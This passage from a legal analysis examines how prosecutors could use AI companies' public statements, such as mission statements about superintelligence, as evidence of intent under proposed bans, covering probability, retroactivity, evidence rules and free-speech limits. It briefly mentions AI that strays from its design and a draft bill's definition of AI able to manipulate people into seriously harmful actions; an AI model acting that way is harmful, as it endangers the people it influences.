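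A court might also hesitate to take a definition of intent from copyright law. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) complain that the majority opinion in *Cox* "mangles the ordinary meaning" of "intent", though they think the decision is good on balance. Mann can imagine lawyers citing *Cox* in future disputes about AI that strays though nobody intentionally designed it to.

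Both decisions probably make explicit statements more valuable to a prosecutor. If judges will not infer a purpose from lawful sales, or from knowledge of what might follow, she needs evidence that someone stated it. But the Colt pistols suggest that she should not rely on words that appeal just as much to an innocent audience.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The following figures are invented. Suppose 200 companies train large models, and 100 of them are pursuing superintelligence. Before any evidence, the chance that a particular company is pursuing it is 50%. The table gives the chance after a juror learns one more fact about the company.

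| What the juror learns | Companies pursuing superintelligence of which it is true | Other companies of which it is true | Chance that the company is pursuing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a ban, it uses the word "superintelligence" | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Before a ban, it calls superintelligence its sole focus | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| After a ban, it uses the word | 5% | 1% | 83% |
| After a ban, it does not use the word | 95% | 99% | 49% |

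In the first row, 150 companies use the word, and 90 of them are pursuing superintelligence. In the second row, 32 companies call superintelligence their sole focus, and 30 of them are pursuing it.

After a ban, almost every company has a reason to avoid the word "superintelligence", so its absence is almost no evidence of a company's purpose. It lowers the estimated probability of a prohibited purpose only from 50% to 49%. A company could not expect much credit for leaving the word off its website, and a prosecutor could not treat the omission as a sign of concealment. For the few companies that still used the word, its use would be much stronger evidence of a prohibited purpose than before the ban.

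These results depend heavily on the starting probability. If only one company in ten were pursuing superintelligence, the claim of sole focus would raise the chance that a company is pursuing it from 10% to about 63%, not to 94%. A juror also could not count the word "superintelligence" and the claim of sole focus as separate evidence, because the claim includes the word.

Even at 94%, juries that convicted all 32 companies claiming this sole focus would convict two innocent ones. The lowest figure, 60%, is above the civil standard, but a judge would be unlikely to infer a prohibited purpose from a word that most innocent companies also use.

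English courts discourage juries from doing this arithmetic. In *R v Adams* (1996), a rape case that depended on DNA evidence, a defence expert showed jurors how to combine probabilities with Bayes' theorem, the formula used in this example. The Court of Appeal criticised the exercise and said jurors should weigh evidence with common sense.

### What makes a statement weightier

Specific wording matters most, because companies with innocent aims are less likely to use it. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 specifies a system, a task and a date. A chatbot company might talk about benefiting humanity, but it would have no reason to announce that target. A specific statement can also help the defence if the company can show that no matching project ever existed.

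A prosecutor would do better with different people describing the same aim to different readers, such as a finance director writing to investors and a research manager writing a job advertisement, than with one statement repeated. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay uses "superintelligence" 55 times, but it is still one statement by one person. SSI and NVIDIA repeated SSI's founding line in a July 2026 announcement, which is some evidence that the aim had lasted two years, though whoever wrote the announcement may have copied the line from SSI's website.

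The speaker's authority matters too, but the most senior person is not always the best source. A chief executive can say what the company is for, but if the trial is about a particular training run, the engineer who planned it may know its purpose far better. Her two-line message to a colleague could be stronger evidence than an essay by the chief executive.

Courts accept that people often carry out their stated intentions. In *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892), a man had written home from Wichita that he was about to leave with a man named Hillmon, and the Supreme Court held that his letters were evidence that he had gone. HeQplanned to leave within days, but a company may describe a project that will take a decade. Under section 10 of ControlAI's draft, a company that continues a banned activity commits the offence on each day it continues. For the intentional offence, the prosecutor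 would need to prove the company's purpose on the days charged, so a statement from the same month would be much better evidence than one from three years earlier.

A statement also carries more weight if the company's spending and research match it, as the quantity of morphine supported the case against Direct Sales.

### Using old statements without punishing them

SSI published its founding statement in 2024, before anyone had proposed either bill. Its lawyers would probably object that using the statement at a trial years later punishes the company retroactively. The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, including laws that make an act criminal after someone has done it. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives similar protection in the United Kingdom.

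The objection would fail if the prosecutor charged only what the company did after the ban. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a man in Georgia had lawfully bought alcohol for his own use before the state made possessing it a crime. A sheriff later seized it from his home. The Supreme Court held that the law was not retroactive, because it penalised him for still having the alcohol, not for having acquired it. A receipt from the purchase would have been good evidence that the bottles were his, even though it predated the law. SSI's founding statement could likewise be used as evidence about what the company did after the ban.

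The UK draft would come into force three months after Royal Assent, which gives companies some time to stop. A company that closed its superintelligence project in those three months would have committed no offence under section 7, whatever it had written in 2024. If a company carried on, the prosecutor could offer its 2024 statement as evidence of what the later work was for. The judge should probably tell the jury that the aim was lawful when the company announced it.

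However, the ban itself makes a statement from before it less reliable as evidence of what a company intends now. Suppose a man in Chicago said in 1918 that he would open the best bar in the city. That is poor evidence that he was running an illegal bar in 1921, because Prohibition gave him a strong reason to drop the plan. Most large companies try to obey the criminal law, and a jury could reasonably assume that many would abandon a project once it became punishable by life imprisonment.

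In the invented figures, there was a 94% chance that a company claiming sole focus was pursuing superintelligence before the ban. If half of the companies pursuing it stopped when the ban arrived, and no new ones started, the chance that the company was still pursuing it afterwards would fall to 47%. The prosecutor would therefore need evidence connecting the old aim with the later work, such as a project that kept the same staff and technical targets.

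### When the company withdraws the statement

If the company deleted its announcement in the week the ban took effect, the deletion could mean that it had given up the project or that it had decided to keep quiet about it. The deletion would support the defence if the company also disbanded its superintelligence team, but if the team went on working under a new name, a jury might well see the deletion as concealment, much as FDA officials counted an importer's website edits against the importer.

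Taking down a web page would not in itself be an offence under the UK draft. The section 19 offence of concealing information covers only what companies must keep or supply under the rules on computing power and precautions. But once the Home Secretary has served a preservation notice, anyone who destroys the documents it specifies could face up to two years in prison. The notice could cover drafts of the mission statement and emails about rewording it, which would be far more informative than the deletion.

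A company might hope to keep the rewording out of an American trial under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which covers later precautions. If somebody falls on a shop's stairs and the shop then fits a handrail, the injured person cannot use the handrail to prove that the shop was negligent. The drafters' notes, in Justia's *Rule 407*, explain that a repair should not be treated as an admission of fault. They quote the English judge Baron Bramwell, who mocked the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The drafters also did not want to discourage people from making things safer.

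The rule's wording leaves some room for the argument. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, points out that the text never defines which measures it covers, so judges have reached inconsistent results. Federal courts disagree, for example, about whether it applies to contract cases. In *Reynolds v. University of Pennsylvania* (2012), an unpublished decision, an appeals court applied the rule to changes the university made to its website after a student complained about its description of his degree programme. No court appears to have considered a reworded corporate mission in a case like this, so what follows is inference.

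Rule 407 would probably not protect the company. The rule covers measures, such as adding a handrail, that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely. Replacing "superintelligence" with "advanced AI" on a website does not make superintelligence less likely. A ban on development also makes the work punishable before anyone has been hurt, so there might be no earlier harm for the rule to apply to. The company would have a better argument if it had shut down a dangerous training programme after an accident, because that is a real precaution.

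Timing would be another obstacle. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014), which sets out that state's version of the rule, notes that a 1997 amendment limited the federal rule to measures taken after the event that caused the harm. The rule would not apply if a company rewrote its mission before the ban, or before the work that led to the charge.

Even if the rule applied, it would exclude only evidence of the change. The prosecutor could still show the jury the original announcement, which is the evidence she wants. She could also mention the rewording for another purpose, such as challenging a witness's credibility (impeachment). If the chief executive testified that the mission had never changed, she could produce both versions.

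### OpenAI's principles of April 2026

OpenAI published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, the day before the Musk trial began. The date alone is weak evidence that the company was playing down AGI for the jury, because it may have had other reasons to publish and a document like this may take months to prepare.

The trial would also have been an odd reason to play down AGI, because neither side disputed that OpenAI was trying to build it. heise online wrote that critics could read OpenAI's new commitment against concentrated power as a response to political pressure and looming regulation. To prove any of these motives, a lawyer would need drafts, emails or testimony from the people who wrote the document.

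OpenAI also probably did not withdraw anything. Altman kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and the Charter stayed online. A prosecutor could show the jury the old text and the new one together, and OpenAI could explain the difference. Rule 407 would be very unlikely to exclude either text, because in April 2026 there was no ban to break and no harm for new principles to prevent.

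The document could matter more if OpenAI rewrites its mission after a ban. Altman wrote that the company must be prepared to update its positions as it learns more. He gave the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing, a worry he now considers misplaced. OpenAI could cite this to show that it revises its views in the ordinary course of business. But Altman also promised to be open about such changes. If OpenAI removed every mention of AGI the week after a ban without explanation, a prosecutor could ask its witnesses why it had broken that promise.

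## Free speech limits on using statements as evidence

Suppose that after a ban on building superintelligence, two companies train the same kind of model on the same number of chips. One has said on its website that it is building superintelligence, and the other has never said what its model is for. A jury convicts the first and acquits the second. Because the companies' laboratory work doesn't explain the different verdicts, the first company could say that the state has punished it for its statement.

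A company's mission statement about AGI may be true, lawful to publish and about a matter of great public importance, and free speech law strongly protects such statements. If the statement is used as evidence to penalize the company, the company is still worse off for having published it. *Conspiracy Law's Threat to Free Speech*, an American law review article, argues that critics of conspiracy law worry about speech that forms the criminal agreement but overlook the use of speech as evidence.

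The prosecutor would reply that the ban applies to the silent company too. If two men each drive to a warehouse with a can of petrol, and one has texted a friend that he is going to burn it down, the text makes him easier to convict, but the other man is just as guilty if he has the same plan. If the other man is only refuelling a generator, he is doing something different, even if it looks similar. This reply works only if the offence is something other than speech.

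### Wisconsin v. Mitchell

The main American case on whether free speech limits the use of statements as evidence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). In 1989, Todd Mitchell asked a group of young black men and boys in Kenosha whether they felt "hyped up to move on some white people". He then pointed out a white boy walking past, and the group beat the boy so badly that he was in a coma for four days. The battery normally carried a maximum sentence of two years in prison, but Wisconsin raised it to seven because Mitchell had chosen his victim by race. A judge sentenced him to four years.

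Mitchell complained that if two attackers committed the same battery, the law allowed a longer sentence for the one with a racial motive, which prosecutors would often prove from what he had said. A company whose statements are used to prove its purpose could make much the same complaint. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with Mitchell that the law punished thought.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not stop prosecutors from using a defendant's words to prove his motive, intent or any other part of the offence. The Court relied on *Haupt v. United States* (1947), in which a father had sheltered his son, a German saboteur. Prosecutors used old conversations in which the father had sympathised with Hitler as evidence that he had acted out of loyalty to Germany and not just parental concern.

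The Court also limited the use of such evidence. In *Haupt*, it told judges to examine the evidence carefully, in case it showed only a lawful difference of opinion with the government. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), prosecutors had told a sentencing jury that a murderer belonged to a white supremacist prison gang. The Court held that this violated his rights because it proved only his "abstract beliefs" and had no connection with the crime.

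By analogy, an executive's essay arguing that machines ought to surpass people would be weak evidence of a prohibited purpose, because someone could believe that without building anything. SSI's statement that its one product is a safe superintelligence describes the company's own work, so *Mitchell* would very probably permit its use as evidence.

### Palm extract, e-cigarettes and shared flights

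The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has applied *Mitchell* to businesses three times. The first case was about saw palmetto, an extract from a dwarf palm. Julian Whitaker and others wanted to sell it with a label saying it might relieve the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. The FDA decided this claim made the extract an unapproved drug, under the same intended-use rule by which honey had counted as a drug.

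Two shops could therefore sell identical capsules, and only the one that printed the claim on its label would break the law. Whitaker argued that the label was truthful and that the First Amendment protected it. In *Whitaker v. Thompson*, Judge Williams (2004) admitted that the lower court's answer looked "completely circular", because the lower court had refused to protect the claim on the ground that the sale was unlawful, when only the claim made it unlawful.

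Williams avoided the circular reasoning by treating the label as evidence of how the seller intended customers to use the extract. That intent made the extract a drug, and under *Mitchell* the FDA could use the seller's words to prove the intent. John Roberts, now Chief Justice, was on the panel.

E-cigarette makers later challenged a law that requires extra review for tobacco products sold as safer than others. They argued that the government was only regulating their message, not using it to discover intent. The D.C. Circuit's *Nicopure opinion* (2019) answered that the same could have been said of the palm extract, and that if a beach ball is marketed as a lifesaving device, the government may consider that marketing when deciding which rules apply to the ball. The court also thought the law was a reasonable way to protect public health even if it did burden speech. The next year, the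 court treated a similar challenge as already settled, according to Justia's *Moose Jooce v. Food & Drug Administration* (2020).

The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objected that the rules stop e-cigarette makers from repeating factual statements that the FDA itself has published. The objection has some force, since a truthful statement is hard to see as mere evidence when the seller needs permission to make it.

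The third case concerned Flytenow, a website where private pilots offered seats to passengers who would share the cost of a flight. Pilots who hold themselves out to the public as offering transport for payment need a commercial licence, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treated pilots' posts on the site as evidence that they were doing this. The D.C. Circuit (2015) upheld the FAA's position in *Flytenow v. FAA*. It noted that emails among friends would probably not count, because they are not offers to the public. Flytenow (2016) argued in its petition to the Supreme Court that the FAA was discriminating against pilots' online posts because of their message. The Court declined to hear the case.

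A ban on building superintelligence would be easier to defend than the FAA's rule in one respect, because a laboratory could violate the ban without saying anything about its work. Communication is part of what the FAA's rule covers, since a pilot who never tells the public about a flight is not holding himself out.

But all three cases involved commercial speech, which American courts protect less than political or scientific speech. A mission statement may contain both kinds. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter promotes Meta, but it also argues against central control of a powerful technology. The prosecutor would do better to rely on *Mitchell* itself, because the statements in *Mitchell* and *Haupt* were not advertising.

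### Caronia and Facteau

*Mitchell* does not help a prosecutor who treats the speech itself as the crime. Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Xyrem, a drug the FDA had approved for narcolepsy. Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use. Caronia promoted Xyrem to a doctor for uses that included muscle disorders and chronic pain. A jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug, and he received a year's probation.

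In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the government argued on appeal that it had used Caronia's sales talk only as evidence of what the drug was intended for. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because prosecutors had highlighted his promotion more than forty times in their closing speeches and never described it as evidence of intent. The trial judge had also told jurors that sales representatives "are not permitted to promote" unapproved uses. The jury could therefore have convicted Caronia just for what he said, so the Second Circuit threw out the conviction.

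The majority assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors could use promotion as evidence in a properly run case. According to Hunton's *Off-Label Marketing Conviction Violates First Amendment*, one judge dissented because she thought prosecutors had used the promotion only as evidence.

A later prosecution avoided the mistake. William Facteau and Patrick Fabian were executives at Acclarent, which made Stratus, a small perforated balloon for use in the sinuses. The FDA had cleared Stratus for use with salt water. Salt water ran straight out of the holes, but they were the right size for Kenalog, a steroid that is thicker than salt water. Acclarent taught surgeons to fill the balloon with Kenalog, or with coffee creamer as a look-alike.

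The trial judge told jurors that they could not convict "based solely on" truthful promotion of an unapproved use, but could consider it as evidence, including evidence of intent. The jury convicted both men of misdemeanours, and the judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000.

The First Circuit upheld the convictions in 2023, reasoning that the First Amendment does not generally apply to speech used to prove intent. It distinguished *Caronia* partly because the prosecutors had relied on "a wide array of evidence", including internal discussions of strategy, according to Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms Convictions of Former Acclarent Executives Related to Off-Label Promotion* (2023).

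Stephen McConnell, a former federal prosecutor, thought the trial court's ruling seemed "at war with itself" because it admitted truthful promotion as evidence of intent, although in his view the men were convicted on counts that did not depend on intent. His criticism would be weaker against a ban on activities "designed to" develop superintelligence, because purpose would be part of the offence.

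The cases suggest that a prosecutor may use a statement to prove an element of an offence other than making the statement, but may not ask the jury to convict the speaker for making it. One test of a statute is whether someone could commit the offence without saying anything. *Caronia* shows that even when a statute passes this test, the prosecutor can lose the conviction by arguing that the speech itself was the crime.

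### Two drafts of a ban

If Congress made it a crime to announce publicly that one aims to build superintelligence, the law would cover people with no means of building it and miss any company that kept quiet about its aim. American courts presume that criminal laws aimed at the content of speech are invalid, unless the speech falls into an unprotected category. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing a catastrophe might well be a compelling interest, but a ban on the work itself would serve it more directly.

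The government could answer that advertising an illegal activity has no constitutional protection, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Flytenow*. That might cover a company that asked investors to fund a banned project. An announcement that makes no such offer is closer to advocating lawbreaking, which *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects unless the speaker is trying to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A plan that may take ten years is unlikely to meet the imminence requirement.

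If Congress copied section 7(1)(a) of ControlAI's draft and punished activities "designed to" develop superintelligence, a company could commit the offence without ever stating its aims, but stating them would not be enough to convict it. The founding statement of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) would be admissible to show what SSI's training was for. The judge should tell jurors not to convict SSI because it wanted superintelligence or said so, and the prosecutor should focus the closing speech on the training runs.

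SSI could also ask for a jury instruction like the one in *Facteau*, so that its truthful statements could not support a conviction by themselves. The court might refuse, because the First Circuit did not hold that the Constitution requires such an instruction. With the instruction, the company in the opening example would have a good chance of acquittal if the prosecutor's only evidence were its website.

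The word "facilitate" in section 7(1)(a) is more troublesome. Suppose a researcher publishes a better training method in the hope that somebody will use it to build superintelligence. Publishing is then the activity, and the draft contains no exception for research papers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, but stressed that people remained free to speak independently of those groups. An American ban might therefore cover advice given to a prohibited project, but applying it to a paper addressed to the whole world would be much harder to justify. A prosecutor who argued that a mission statement "facilitates" superintelligence by attracting engineers would repeat the prosecution's mistake in *Caronia*.

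Companies might respond to a ban by no longer speaking plainly about their aims, which would leave the public and regulators less informed. In *Mitchell*, the Supreme Court thought it too speculative that people would hide their bigotry in case they later committed a crime, but self-censorship is a more realistic worry for an AI company whose lawyers check every post. The best reply is that the recklessness offence does not depend on what a company says, so silence would not protect a company that ignored a substantial risk.

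### Article 10 and the UK bill

In the United Kingdom, the company would rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to hold opinions and to share information and ideas. The state may restrict this freedom if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, including national security and the prevention of crime. Courts ask whether the restriction is proportionate. No court appears to have applied Article 10 to a corporate mission statement used as evidence of a crime, so the following is inference.

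A British court might not dismiss the objection as quickly as the First Circuit did. In 2020, the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated Article 10 by detaining Selahattin Demirtaş, an opposition leader, on terrorism charges that rested largely on his political speeches. It criticised the Turkish courts for treating the speeches as enough to link him to an armed organisation. Article 10 can therefore still apply when speech is described as evidence.

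A prosecution under section 7 would probably still be proportionate if the training plans and spending corroborated the company's statement. The penalty would be for the work, and preventing serious damage to national security is an obvious reason to punish it. A case that relied almost entirely on a chief executive's essays would be more vulnerable to challenge.

Making it an offence to announce the aim would clearly restrict expression. Parliament has created speech offences, such as encouraging terrorism under the Terrorism Act 2006, so Article 10 does not rule them out. But the government would have to explain why it needed to punish the announcement when it could already punish the work and use the announcement to help prove it.

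British judges could not strike the offence down as American judges could. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires them to interpret legislation compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights as far as possible. If they cannot, the higher courts may declare the legislation incompatible, but it stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it.

ControlAI's draft bill mentions Article 10 only once, in section 5, which defines an AI system's capability to manipulate people into seriously harmful actions. The definition excludes any expression, opinion or other conduct by the persuaded person that Article 10 protects. For example, a system's ability to persuade a man to write an angry but lawful article would not count, while its ability to persuade him to burn down a warehouse could. The exception covers the persuaded person's conduct, not a company's statements about its own aims.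 The company would still have its ordinary Article 10 rights, because the Human Rights Act applies to criminal courts whether or not the bill mentions it.
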